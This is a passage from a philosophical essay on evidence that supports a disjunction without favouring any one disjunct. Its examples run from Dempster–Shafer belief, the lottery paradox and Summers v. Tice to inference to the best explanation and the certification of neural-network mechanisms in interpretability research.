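| Ben | 0.45 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Someone else | 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |

Before the guard spoke, all the mass was on "one of the ten", so the belief in "Ada or Ben" was zero, as was the belief in each suspect's guilt. His testimony raises the belief in "Ada or Ben" to 0.9 but leaves the belief in each suspect's guilt at zero. The belief in Ada's innocence is also zero, so a belief of zero in her guilt does not mean that anyone thinks she is innocent.

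A disjunct gains belief when evidence distinguishes it from the other. Suppose a colleague, with an independent 0.5 chance of being reliable in the same sense, says that it wasn't Ben. Dempster's rule for combining evidence multiplies the masses and assigns each product to what the two statements jointly establish. If both witnesses are reliable, the thief is Ada, so the belief that it was Ada becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the belief in "Ada or Ben" stays at 0.9. The Bayesian gave Ada 0.45 before the colleague spoke, only because there were two suspects.

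The last column of the table shows a related approach, imprecise probability, which represents an opinion by a set of probability functions instead of a single function. Here the set contains every function that gives "Ada or Ben" a probability of at least 0.9, and the lowest probability for each claim across the set equals its Dempster–Shafer belief.

This approach makes it hard to learn from evidence. In the original infection example, where both viruses outlast the antibiotics, suppose the doctor knows only that the viruses share a prior of 0.2, and so allows A any prior from 0 to 0.2. After the treatment fails, the probability of "A or B" rises to 0.962 and the range for A becomes 0 to 0.962. The lowest probabilities of A and B both stay at zero, so by this measure the evidence supports only the disjunction. But every function that gave A a nonzero probability now gives it a higher one.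 The lowest probability of A stays at zero only because the set includes a function that gave A a prior of zero, and no later evidence could raise that function's probability for A. If the doctor requires a prior of at least 0.02 for each virus, the lowest probability of each rises from 0.02 to 0.096, and the failed treatment supports both.

### Is ignorance a probability?

Norton (2011) argues in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that an additive measure cannot represent ignorance. If probabilities add, a low probability for a claim forces a high one for its negation, so a low value has to mean disbelief. Shafer's example is whether there is life in orbit around Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about it should be confident neither that there is life nor that there is none. Assigning one half to each cannot be a general way to represent ignorance, because three or more mutually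 exclusive claims cannot all have probability one half.

Norton's own proposal for complete ignorance gives the same value to every claim that could be either true or false. "A or B" gets this value, and so do A and B, even if A and B can't both be true. He supports this with an old puzzle about a glass of wine and water, where we know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 2. If we divide this range into three equal intervals, ignorance seems to require a probability of 1/3 for each, including the interval from 1/2 to 1. But a ratio of wine to water between 1/2 and 1 is the same as a ratio of water to wine between 1 and 2, which covers two of the three equal intervals for water to wine. By the same reasoning, each of those two intervals also gets 1/3, so a disjunction has the same probability as each of its disjuncts. Norton concludes that ignorance is not a probability,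 though most people conclude instead that something is wrong with treating the intervals alike.

Norton also describes an "inductive disjunctive fallacy". Someone commits it by spreading probability evenly over many rivals they are ignorant about, then concluding that the disjunction of nearly all of them is nearly certain. His example is Peter van Inwagen's answer to why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argues that there is only one way for nothing to exist and infinitely many ways for something to exist, so the probability that something exists should be 1. Norton replies that if we are ignorant about each possibility, we are still ignorant about the disjunction.

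The fallacy is real, but the storeroom case differs because we assumed that ten people had equal access and that one of them took the box, which gives some reason to treat them alike. Norton's objection is strongest where nobody knows enough to say which cases are equally probable.

One traditional Bayesian reply is that beliefs which violate the addition rule lead to bad bets. Suppose a woman thinks 90 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Ada or Ben is guilty, but that zero is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Ada is guilty, and for one that pays $1 if Ben is. A bookmaker can sell her the first ticket for 90 cents and get the other two from her for nothing. If Ada or Ben is guilty, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If neither is, no ticket pays. She loses 90 cents in every case.

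This argument assumes that she would take either side of a bet at the same price. Norton points out that a person may never be indifferent between the two sides, or may refuse to bet. Defenders of Shafer's theory can treat belief as the most she would pay for a ticket and set a different price for selling. She would then pay nothing for a ticket on Ada but wouldn't sell one for less than $1, so the bookmaker's scheme fails. Norton also reports Alan Hájek's observation that the argument has a mirror image. A bookmaker who reversed all three trades would guarantee her a gain of 90 cents.

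Norton's deeper objection is that betting is a separate matter from evidential support. Whether the motion of the galaxies supports a prediction about the universe billions of years from now does not depend on what anyone would bet on it. That seems right about evidence, but it doesn't help someone who has to act. If the manager can insure against Ada's guilt at 30 cents per dollar of cover, she can conclude from a probability of 0.45 that the price is good, but she can't judge the price from a range of 0 to 1.

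The other Bayesian reply is that equal probabilities are only a starting point, which later evidence will correct. This works if the later evidence favors one disjunct over the other. If it doesn't, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, so the manager who began with an arbitrary equal split between Ada and Ben will still have one at the end.

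## What may be believed or inferred when no disjunct is singled out

In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, one of which must win, a ticket holder can be certain that some ticket will win without believing of any particular ticket that it will. But each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so if a probability of 0.99 is enough for belief, she should believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together, those thousand beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which she knows to be false.

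Henry Kyburg published this lottery paradox in 1961. It depends on three assumptions:

- A person should believe a claim exactly when its probability exceeds a fixed threshold below 1. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke.
- A person who believes two claims should also believe their conjunction.
- A person's beliefs should not contradict one another.

Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the paradox returns with a larger lottery. The paradox also arises for any disjunction with enough rival disjuncts. When Ada and Ben are the only suspects, each with a 0.5 probability of guilt, the manager believes neither that Ada is guilty nor that she is innocent. But before anyone checked the lock, there were ten suspects, each with a 0.1 probability of guilt. With a threshold of 0.85, the manager should then have believed each of the ten innocent, even though she knew that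 one of them was guilty.

Kyburg gave up the second assumption. The preface paradox, which McCain and Poston (2024) discuss in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, gives his choice some support. An author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that errors remain. She therefore believes a long disjunction (the first claim is false, or the second is, and so on) while rejecting each disjunct. McCain and Poston hold that the evidence for each claim can be good enough for belief without making the claim certain. If she gave up every claim that might be mistaken, she would have to give up all of them. The drawback of Kyburg's solution is that she can no longer combine her beliefs freely. If fifty independent claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.61.

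Hannes Leitgeb keeps the rule about conjunctions and asks for more than a high probability. Leitgeb, in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, calls a claim X stable if

P(X | Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has a positive probability

where r is at least one half. A stable claim remains probable whatever one learns, short of something that refutes it. On this theory, a person's beliefs are a stable claim and everything that follows from it.

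"Ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because given that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win, the probability that ticket 1 loses is one half, which doesn't exceed r. Any claim that rules out one ticket but not another fails the same test, so the ticket holder can believe that some ticket will win but not that any particular ticket will lose. Mierzewski (2018) describes the rule as a formal solution to the paradox.

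Stability does not require certainty. The guard's testimony gave "Ada or Ben" a probability of 0.9, with 0.45 for each suspect and 0.1 for everyone else. The most damaging supposition that leaves the disjunction possible is that one of the two is innocent. If Ben is innocent, the probability of "Ada or Ben" drops to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, which is still above one half. The manager may therefore believe the disjunction, but not that Ada did it, because that claim has a probability of only one half given "Ada or Ben".

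A disjunction as probable as "Ada or Ben" can be unstable if it has more disjuncts. Suppose that in a larger firm the guard narrows the thief down to twenty equally suspect people, and the disjunction again has a probability of 0.9. Each suspect then has a probability of 0.045. If nineteen turn out to be innocent, the probability that the thief was on the guard's list falls to 0.045/0.145, or 0.31. With r at one half, that is too low for the disjunction to be stable. At this value of r, a disjunction of n equally probable rivals with total probability s is stable only if s/n is greater than 1 − s. When s is 0.9, that allows at most eight disjuncts.

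Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. The case of the twenty suspects seems to support this, since most people would believe the guard. Leitgeb's condition also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Splitting Ada's guilt into twenty equally likely ways of committing the theft would make "Ada or Ben" unstable too. Douven and Rott report that Rott calculated how often a random probability distribution yields an informative set of beliefs, and that this happens much more often under a similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly than under Leitgeb's.

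### Two hunters and one injured eye

Courts sometimes have to act on a disjunction that nobody can narrow down. Carter (1948) describes such a case in *Summers v. Tice*, his opinion for California's supreme court. On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. Tice flushed a quail, which flew between Summers and the other two. Tice and Simonson, who were 75 yards from Summers, both fired at it in his direction, although they could see him and knew where he was. One pellet hit Summers in the eye and another in the upper lip.

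Both men had used 12-gauge shotguns and the same size of shot. Tice claimed that Simonson had admitted to others that the shots were his, but the trial judge evidently did not believe this evidence. The judge found that both men had been negligent and Summers had not, and held both men liable.

The hypotheses "Tice hit Summers" and "Simonson hit Summers" overlap, since a pellet from each gun could have hit him. But the damages depended mainly on the injury to his eye, and only one gun could have fired the pellet that caused it. A plaintiff in a civil case ordinarily has to show that the defendant probably caused the harm. Summers could not show this of either man because both were equally likely to have fired that pellet, and on appeal both argued that the judgment against them could not stand.

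The court upheld the judgment without deciding whose pellet it was. It shifted the burden of proof to the defendants, so that each had to clear himself if he could. Carter reasons that both men had wronged Summers and put him in the position of having to say which of them hit him. If one could escape liability because of the doubt, so could the other, and Summers would get nothing. Carter adds that defendants are usually better placed to produce evidence about what happened. Each man was liable for all the damage, and the two could settle between themselves how to divide it.

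Earlier courts had reached similar results by treating hunters who fired at the same time as acting together. Carter thought this stretched the idea of joint action. He preferred to say openly that the alternative was to excuse two negligent people because one of them had done no harm.

The decision does not turn support for a disjunction into support for either disjunct. The probability that Tice fired the pellet was about one half both before and after the ruling, which changed only the question he had to answer. The manager could not use the same reasoning to dismiss both Ada and Ben, because one of them has done nothing except open a door they were allowed to open. In Summers's case, by contrast, the evidence established that each man had done wrong, and only the claim about whose shot caused the injury was disjunctive.

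### The best explanation and its rivals

Scientists and detectives often argue that a hypothesis is true because it explains the facts better than any other. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. McCain and Poston (2019) examine a simple objection to it in *Dispelling the Disjunction Objection to Explanatory Inference*. A hypothesis may explain the evidence better than each of its rivals and still be less probable than the disjunction of those rivals. Someone who infers the best explanation will then accept a claim that is probably false.

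Schupbach retells their example in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*. There are three coins. One is fair, one lands heads three times in four, and one lands heads one time in four. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it four times, getting heads, tails, tails, heads. The fair coin is clearly the best single explanation of this result, with a likelihood of 0.0625 against 0.035 for each biased coin. But its posterior probability is only 0.47, so the probability that the coin is biased one way or the other is 0.53.

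According to Schupbach, McCain and Poston respond by restricting the rule to cases where the best explanation is also good enough, which requires it to be more probable than not. In the coin case, the best explanation doesn't meet this requirement, so the rule does not apply and nobody has to infer anything.

Schupbach considers this restriction ad hoc and attributes the objection to a hidden assumption that the best explanation must be one of the individual hypotheses on the list. If disjunctions and conjunctions of those hypotheses can compete too, the best explanation may be an agnostic one. His example is Parkinson's disease, which can result from single genes, exposure to chemicals such as pesticides, or combinations of the two. A clinician who knows nothing about a patient's genes or history should conclude only that one of several causes was at work. With more evidence, the best explanation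 may be a conjunction, such as pesticide exposure combined with a genetic susceptibility.

To compare these options, he needs a score that doesn't always favour the weakest claim or the strongest. A posterior probability always favours adding disjuncts. A measure such as the ratio of posterior to prior takes no account of the improbability of a more specific claim, so it favours adding any detail that makes the evidence even slightly more likely. Schupbach uses a compromise that I. J. Good developed in 1968:

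score(H) = log [P(E | H) × √P(H) / P(E)]

By Bayes' theorem, this equals the average of the logarithm of the posterior and the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior. The score therefore gives equal weight to high-probability support and incremental support. With base-10 logarithms, the coin case gives the following values.

| Conclusion after four flips | Posterior | Score |
|---|---|---|
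| Fair coin | 0.47 | −0.089 |
| Coin biased towards heads (or towards tails) | 0.26 | −0.339 |
| One of the biased coins | 0.53 | −0.188 |
| Fair or biased towards heads | 0.74 | −0.045 |
| One of the three coins | 1 | 0 |

The winning hypothesis is "one of the three coins", which was certain from the start and explains nothing. Four flips are too few to support a more specific conclusion. If four more flips bring the total to four heads and four tails, the fair coin wins with a score of 0.025 and a posterior probability of 0.61.

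The score also gives sensible results for the patient whose antibiotics failed. When both viruses outlast the treatment, the first virus scores 0.18 and "one virus or the other" scores 0.33, so the disjunction is the better explanation. When the second virus usually clears up by itself, the first scores 0.43 and the disjunction 0.32, so the doctor should name the first virus.

The objection still applies in other cases. Schupbach gives an example in which a hypothesis with a prior of 0.2 and a posterior of 0.4975 has the highest score, ahead of its own negation. He accepts this result. Following William James, he says that an inquirer aims both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that always requiring a probability above one half serves only the second aim. McCain and Poston make a related point about Bas van Fraassen's argument that a theory's informativeness gives no reason to believe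 it. Every uncertain belief a person adds makes it less likely that all her beliefs are true, so a rule against lowering that probability would forbid almost any new belief.

That is a good reason not to retreat to the safest disjunction every time, but it doesn't justify believing something that is probably false. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.4975 may be the best one to investigate next, but a person who needs a true answer today should accept McCain and Poston's restriction and believe only the disjunction.

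### Elimination and the explanation nobody listed

One can also get from a disjunction to one of its disjuncts by eliminating the others. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, rejects inference to the best explanation but defends what he calls inference to the only explanation. The investigator assumes that some explanation exists and rules out candidates until one is left. If the list of candidates is complete, this is ordinary deduction, from "A or B" and "not B" to A. But assuming that some explanation exists doesn't guarantee that it is on the list.

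Davey (2023), in *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, describes someone who comes home to find a houseplant torn up and soil on the faces of both the dog and the cat. Davey doubts that the owner could infer even "the dog or the cat" from such confusing evidence. Suppose the dog and the cat each have a probability of 0.45, and the catch-all, that something else did it, has 0.1. If the owner learns that the cat was locked in another room, the dog's probability rises to 0.82, but the catch-all's also rises, to 0.18. Clearing the cat is equally good evidence for every remaining possibility, including those nobody has thought of.

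When a disjunction has many disjuncts, eliminating them one by one can end up favouring the catch-all, as it would if nineteen of the guard's twenty suspects turned out to be innocent. With r at one half, a disjunction is stable exactly when eliminating disjuncts can never lower its probability to one half or less.

Van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection (1989), as Dellsén explains it in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017), is that all the hypotheses people have come up with so far may be false. Choosing the best of them then gives a false answer, however skilfully one chooses.

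*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey 2024) distinguishes two kinds of case. In the easy kind, an investigator has overlooked something obvious and only needs to think more carefully. For example, a man finds a mess in his kitchen and is so angry with one roommate that it never occurs to him that the other may have made it. In the hard kind, even the best experts with the fullest list of explanations have no right to believe the leading one. Davey's example is a search for Bigfoot in a poorly understood forest. After many fruitless searches, "there is no Bigfoot here" explains the failures better than any available alternative. But the searchers keep making unexpected discoveries about the forest, and they cannot tell whether the next one will make some other explanation just as good.

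Davey therefore proposes a stricter rule. We may believe an explanation if we have good reason to think both that it is the best one easily available and that it would remain the best if inquiry continued freely. He accepts the odd consequence that if an asteroid destroyed the forest, it could become easier to justify the belief that Bigfoot had not lived there, because no further evidence could turn up. He also admits that anyone with enough evidence to satisfy the second condition may already have enough to believe the hypothesis directly, which would make the rule redundant.

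The second condition requires evidence against hypotheses that nobody has formulated. Davey uses Deborah Mayo's account of how people can get such evidence. A detective can show that the killer was under six feet tall without examining every six-footer. Jean Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles suspended in a liquid, to find out whether something outside the liquid caused it. He argued that any outside cause would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. His experiments found no such pattern, so he could likewise reject all outside causes at once.

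The same approach works for the houseplant. Suppose the owner finds soil from the plant's pot on the dog's nose, and this is ten times as likely if the dog tore up the plant as it is under the catch-all hypothesis. The probability that the dog did it then rises from 0.82 to 0.98. Davey holds that in such a case the evidence itself justifies blaming the dog, without any comparison with rival hypotheses. He is right that eliminating the cat was not enough. But the soil is evidence that the dog did it only because soil on the dog's nose would be less likely if something else had torn up the plant, so the strength of the evidence still depends on the alternatives.

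### What every disjunct implies

Perrin could reject a disjunction without listing its disjuncts because they all had the same consequence, which turned out to be false. A shared consequence is also useful when the disjunction is probable. If A entails C and B entails C, then C is true whenever "A or B" is, so

P(C | E) ≥ P(A or B | E)

If Ada and Ben both work in accounts, the manager can be as confident that somebody in accounts took the box as she is that Ada or Ben did, even without evidence about which of them it was. She may be more confident, since someone else in accounts could have taken it.

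When rival disjuncts only make C probable, the averaging rule for likelihoods applies to C too, so "A or B" makes C at least as probable as one of the disjuncts does. If the disjuncts overlap, "A or B" may make C less probable than either of them does. When two fair coins are tossed, for example, the probability that both landed heads is one half given that the first did, or given that the second did, but only one third given that at least one did.

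The most familiar use of a shared consequence is the inference from a correlation to a causal connection. Suppose a survey finds that people who drink more coffee sleep worse. Coffee may keep people awake, poor sleepers may drink coffee to get through the day, or something else, such as night shifts, may cause both. The correlation could also arise without any causal connection between coffee and sleep. It may be a coincidence, which a large enough sample makes very unlikely. Or it may come from how respondents were selected, for example if coffee drinkers who slept badly were especially keen to answer. A properly random sample with few refusals rules that out.

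The numbers in the table are illustrative, and we assume that at most one of the three hypothesized causes is at work. The correlation has a likelihood of 0.8 on each causal hypothesis and 0.02 if there is no connection. The second figure is low because the survey makes chance and selection unlikely explanations, though it does not rule them out. The last two columns give the results of an experiment described below.

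| Hypothesis | Prior | After the correlation | Experiment: sleep differs | Experiment: no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.10 | 0.241 | 0.851 | 0.032 |
| Y causes X | 0.10 | 0.241 | 0.047 | 0.307 |
| Common cause | 0.20 | 0.482 | 0.095 | 0.614 |
| No causal connection | 0.60 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| Some causal connection | 0.40 | 0.964 | 0.993 | 0.954 |

The correlation raises the probability of a causal connection to 0.964 but leaves each kind of connection below one half. The probabilities of all three kinds rise by the same factor, so the survey doesn't favour one direction over the other. An insurer who only wants to predict who sleeps badly can still use the correlation, as long as conditions stay the same. Someone thinking of giving up coffee to sleep better needs to know that X causes Y, which the three hypotheses do not all imply.

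The list of non-causal explanations may also be incomplete. If the questionnaire's score for poor sleep included a point for drinking coffee in the evening, X and Y would be correlated by definition, and a researcher who had ruled out only chance and selection would wrongly infer a causal connection.

To find the direction, the researcher has to intervene on X. She can toss a coin for each volunteer to decide whether they drink ordinary or decaffeinated coffee for a month. Neither the volunteers' sleep nor their working hours can now influence how much caffeine they get, so if the two groups sleep differently, caffeine is probably the reason. Suppose the experiment would show a difference nine times in ten if X causes Y, and one time in twenty otherwise. A difference then raises the probability that X causes Y from 0.241 to 0.851. This doesn't show that caffeine is the only link, because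 without the table's simplifying assumption, night shifts could also affect both coffee drinking and sleep.

If the groups sleep equally well, the probability that X causes Y drops to 0.032, and the researcher is left with a shorter disjunction in which either poor sleep causes coffee drinking or both have a common cause. The probability of a common cause rises to 0.614, but only because its prior was twice that of the other remaining hypothesis. To separate the two, she would have to intervene on Y, for instance by treating a random selection of the poor sleepers and checking whether they then drink less coffee.

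## Inferring a network's mechanism from limited experiments

Researchers can intervene on a neural network much more freely than on people's coffee drinking. They can read every weight (the numbers that training adjusts), overwrite any internal value and rerun the network under the same conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can do all this and still not know how the network solves its task. The procedure emerged from training, without a programmer designing it, as a huge number of multiplications with nothing to mark where one step of an algorithm ends and the next begins. Correct answers don't show which procedure the network uses either, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Researchers therefore have to infer the mechanism by forming and testing hypotheses, as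 other scientists do for causes they cannot see.

### Three mechanisms and two tests

The calculation for the patient whose antibiotics failed also applies here. Suppose a network has learned to do arithmetic by exactly one of three mechanisms. A and B are general algorithms, with priors of 0.1 each, and C is a store of memorised answers, with a prior of 0.8. The network then answers correctly on inputs that were not in its training data. Either algorithm guarantees this result, while memorisation gives it a probability of 0.01. The probabilities of A and B therefore rise to 0.481 each, and the probability of "A or B" rises to 0.962. As with the viruses, no number of further tests of this kind could raise either A or B individually above one half.

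The 0.01 mostly reflects the chance that test questions leaked into the training data, since a network that had only memorised answers would be very unlikely to guess a whole test set correctly. If there was a leak, the researcher would learn no more from a second test drawn from the same file than the doctor learned from a second course of the same antibiotic.

The researcher has to look inside the network to tell A from B. Suppose she ablates a part that A needs and B doesn't, and the network starts to fail. This result has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is A, 0.1 if it is B and 0.5 if it is C.

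| Mechanism | Before the internal test | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one general algorithm) | 0.481 | 0.9 | 0.433 | 0.865 |
| B (another general algorithm) | 0.481 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| C (memorised answers) | 0.038 | 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The ablation leaves the probability of "A or B" at 0.962, because the average of A's and B's likelihoods is 0.5, the same as C's. It only shifts probability between A and B, whereas success on unseen inputs raised the probability of "A or B" without favouring one over the other. With a threshold of 0.9, "A or B" still has high-probability support, but neither A nor B has it alone.

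*Verdict*, a page in an online framework for judging claims about mechanisms, calls a claim "underdetermined" when the evidence is about equally likely under each competing account, so that the ratio of their probabilities depends mainly on the priors. One example involves a circuit that completes docstrings, the descriptions programmers attach to Python functions. The network may track which variable name belongs to which argument, or it may copy whatever stands at a fixed distance. Experiments that transplanted internal activity from one run to another fit both accounts. Prompts that list the variable names in a different order from the arguments would distinguish them, because the two accounts then predict different outputs.

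The framework applies this label regardless of how strong the evidence is, so a circuit can have strong causal evidence while its interpretation remains underdetermined. Researchers who use the label should state what each rival account predicts and describe at least one experiment that would distinguish them. The framework lists three ways to resolve the underdetermination: an experiment favours one account, the accounts turn out to be equivalent, or a more general account replaces them all.

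### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 11 + 3 = 2. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn it in different ways. Both algorithms named in the title begin by placing the two numbers at angles u and v on a circle.

The "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, multiplies coordinates to get the angle u + v:

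cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

midpoint = cos((u − v)/2) × (cos((u + v)/2), sin((u + v)/2))

The midpoint lies in the direction (u + v)/2 or directly opposite, and doubling either angle gives u + v. For 11 and 3, the midpoint lies towards 1 o'clock, and doubling 1 gives 2. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. Networks handle this by using several circles with the numbers arranged differently on each, so a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on the others.

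A network's success on unseen sums supports "clock or pizza" without favouring either. But a pizza network should be less confident when its two inputs are nearly opposite, while a clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance between them. Zhong and colleagues used this difference, among others, to tell the two apart. They also found that networks that learned how much attention to give each input tended towards the clock, while those with fixed, equal attention tended towards the pizza. Someone who knows the network's design therefore has good reason to assign the two unequal priors.

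Some of their networks ran several algorithms in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. So "this network uses the clock" and "this network uses the pizza" can both be true or both be false. The A, B, C example is simpler than the real case in both respects.

More recently, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) examines how different the two algorithms are. All possible pairs of angles (u, v) form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and addition maps this torus onto a circle. The paper's hypothesis is that networks of different designs all compute this map and differ only in their intermediate representations. The shared map alone is weak evidence that the algorithms are the same, because any network that starts with two angles and ends with the angle of their sum computes it. Stronger evidence would have to come from how much the intermediate representations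 have in common.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a more specific shared structure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. On a twelve-hour clock, the hours that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 5 is in both lists.

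One of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, which adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, does something similar. It has a cluster of neurons with a frequency of 15, so the cluster's contribution to the output peaks every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers. This narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. Clusters with other frequencies narrow it to other sets, and the peaks coincide at the correct answer. A clock network shows the same pattern.

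If this is right, "clock or pizza" supports the fairly informative conclusion that the network combines several periodic patterns that agree at the right answer. But the clock and the pizza are still different mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's own internal activity. An explanation with the wrong intermediate steps fails that test even if it predicts every answer correctly. To predict what the network will do when she alters one of those steps, a researcher needs to know which algorithm it uses.

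### Matrices and cosets

In a related dispute, over how networks perform group multiplication, a third account replaced both disjuncts. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as two in succession. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks represent each element of the group as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that networks instead use cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, the hours 0, 4 and 8 form a smaller group, and 1, 5 and 9 are one of its cosets.

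In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross concluded that each of the two earlier accounts had captured part of the structure. Their *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* tests an explanation by using it to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. The proof works only if the explanation captures enough of what the network does. Their own account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks they trained on the rearrangements of five objects, while the earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee.

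Someone who treated "matrix multiplication or cosets" as a complete list, and inferred the coset account from evidence against matrix multiplication, would have had an incomplete explanation. This is van Fraassen's bad lot again, although both members of this lot were partly right. Wu and colleagues' account may not be final either, since it gave no such guarantee for more than half of their networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* has since extended the coset idea to modular addition. Because 59 is prime, a 59-hour clock contains no smaller group except 0 by itself, so its cosets can only be approximate.

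### What experiments can separate

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, explain in general terms when an experiment can settle a claim about a mechanism. They define a certificate as a rule for when to assert the claim such that, if the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it is at most α, whatever the true mechanism and however long the experiment runs. How hard a claim is to certify depends on the information distance, D*, between the true mechanism and the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. D* is the average log-likelihood ratio per trial between the two mechanisms when the researcher divides her trials among the available experiments as well as possible.

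If D* is zero, a certificate asserts the claim with a probability of at most α, even if the claim is true and the researcher runs trials forever. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to succeed obeys

average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

For α = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3. He and colleagues prove that an experimenter who starts with no knowledge of the mechanism can come arbitrarily close to this minimum, in proportion, as α shrinks. When evidence does not discriminate, the distance is zero, because each likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

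They illustrate this with two networks of four units. In the first, each unit fires when an odd number of the other three are active, with occasional random errors. In the second, the units form a chain in which each copies the one before it, also with errors. The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two updates later. In both networks the output matches the input 57.8 percent of the time, whatever state the other units started in.

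The networks still differ in integrated information, which is 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second. Integrated information measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states would be lost under the least damaging cut. A contested theory identifies it with consciousness, but He and colleagues use it only as an example of a quantity that is hard to measure. Recording a single interior unit takes about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1, while recording all four units takes about four trials.

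The two networks give identical outputs only at the delay the experimenter chose. Reading the outputs after one update, or after three, would have distinguished them without any internal recording. He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network of this general type, in which activity can feed back, has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input–output behaviour at any one chosen delay. Anyone who claims that behaviour "cannot" decide between two mechanisms should therefore specify which behaviour has been tested.

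Internal access may also be insufficient. When the experimenter cannot record one of the four units, networks whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings. Any valid 95 percent interval must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however much data she collects. Even with full access, certifying a claim that is true by a wide margin can take many trials, because integrated information jumps at certain boundaries between mechanisms. Close to one of these boundaries, integrated information exceeds half a bit by 0.39 bits, but the number of trials needed to certify that it exceeds half a bit grows with the inverse square of the distance to the boundary.

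The same problem appears in networks that nobody designed to illustrate it. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, with six hidden units each, to report whether a binary sequence had so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To find the circuit in each network, they replaced the activity of some units with those units' activity on a different input and checked whether the output followed that input. They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this works more than 90 percent of the time.

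Ten of the networks had a circuit of size two, nineteen had one of size three, and one had one of size four. Perfect accuracy is therefore compatible with a size of two, three or four. These frequencies would at least provide reasonable priors for another network trained in the same way, with a probability of about 0.63 for a circuit of size three.

### Certifying that some set suffices

"Some set of at most three parts suffices" is a disjunction with one disjunct for each such set. He and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They selected 14 attention heads, components that pass information between words. These form 470 sets of at most three, including the empty set, so the disjunction has 470 disjuncts. The disjuncts overlap, because more than one set may suffice.

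Their method gives each candidate set a score that starts at 1 and rises as evidence accumulates that the set's success rate exceeds the threshold. If the true rate does not exceed the threshold, the expected score never rises above 1. If no set suffices, the expected average of all the scores also never rises above 1, and the probability that the average ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A researcher who asserts the disjunction when the average reaches 20 will therefore make a false assertion at most 5 percent of the time.

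This lets a researcher certify the disjunction without naming a set. With 470 candidates, the average score reaches 20 when the scores add up to 9,400. If the researcher instead chose one set from the 470 to certify, a standard correction for that choice would require that set alone to score 9,400. If two sets scored 4,700 each and the others scored almost nothing, the researcher could assert that some set suffices but could not certify either one.

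In practice, most of the evidence for the disjunction usually comes from one set. He et al. prove that the information distance for "some set suffices" equals the distance for its best set. Their procedure also runs most of its trials on whichever set is ahead. But the 5 percent guarantee covers only the disjunction, so they test the leading set separately on fresh prompts.

They did this for seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, after registering in advance each claim and the resources they predicted it would require. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, and for each of these the leading set also exceeded the threshold on the fresh prompts. For five sets, the margin was too small for a 99 percent interval to rule out failure. The three claims they could not certify had a threshold of 98 percent, and the best sets succeeded only 98.0 to 98.1 percent of the time.

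The number of interventions needed depends heavily on this margin. In one GPT-2-type model, a pair of heads succeeded 96.3 percent of the time, and certifying that some pair exceeds 90 percent took a median of 528 interventions. In another, the best pair succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, and certifying the same claim took 72,728.

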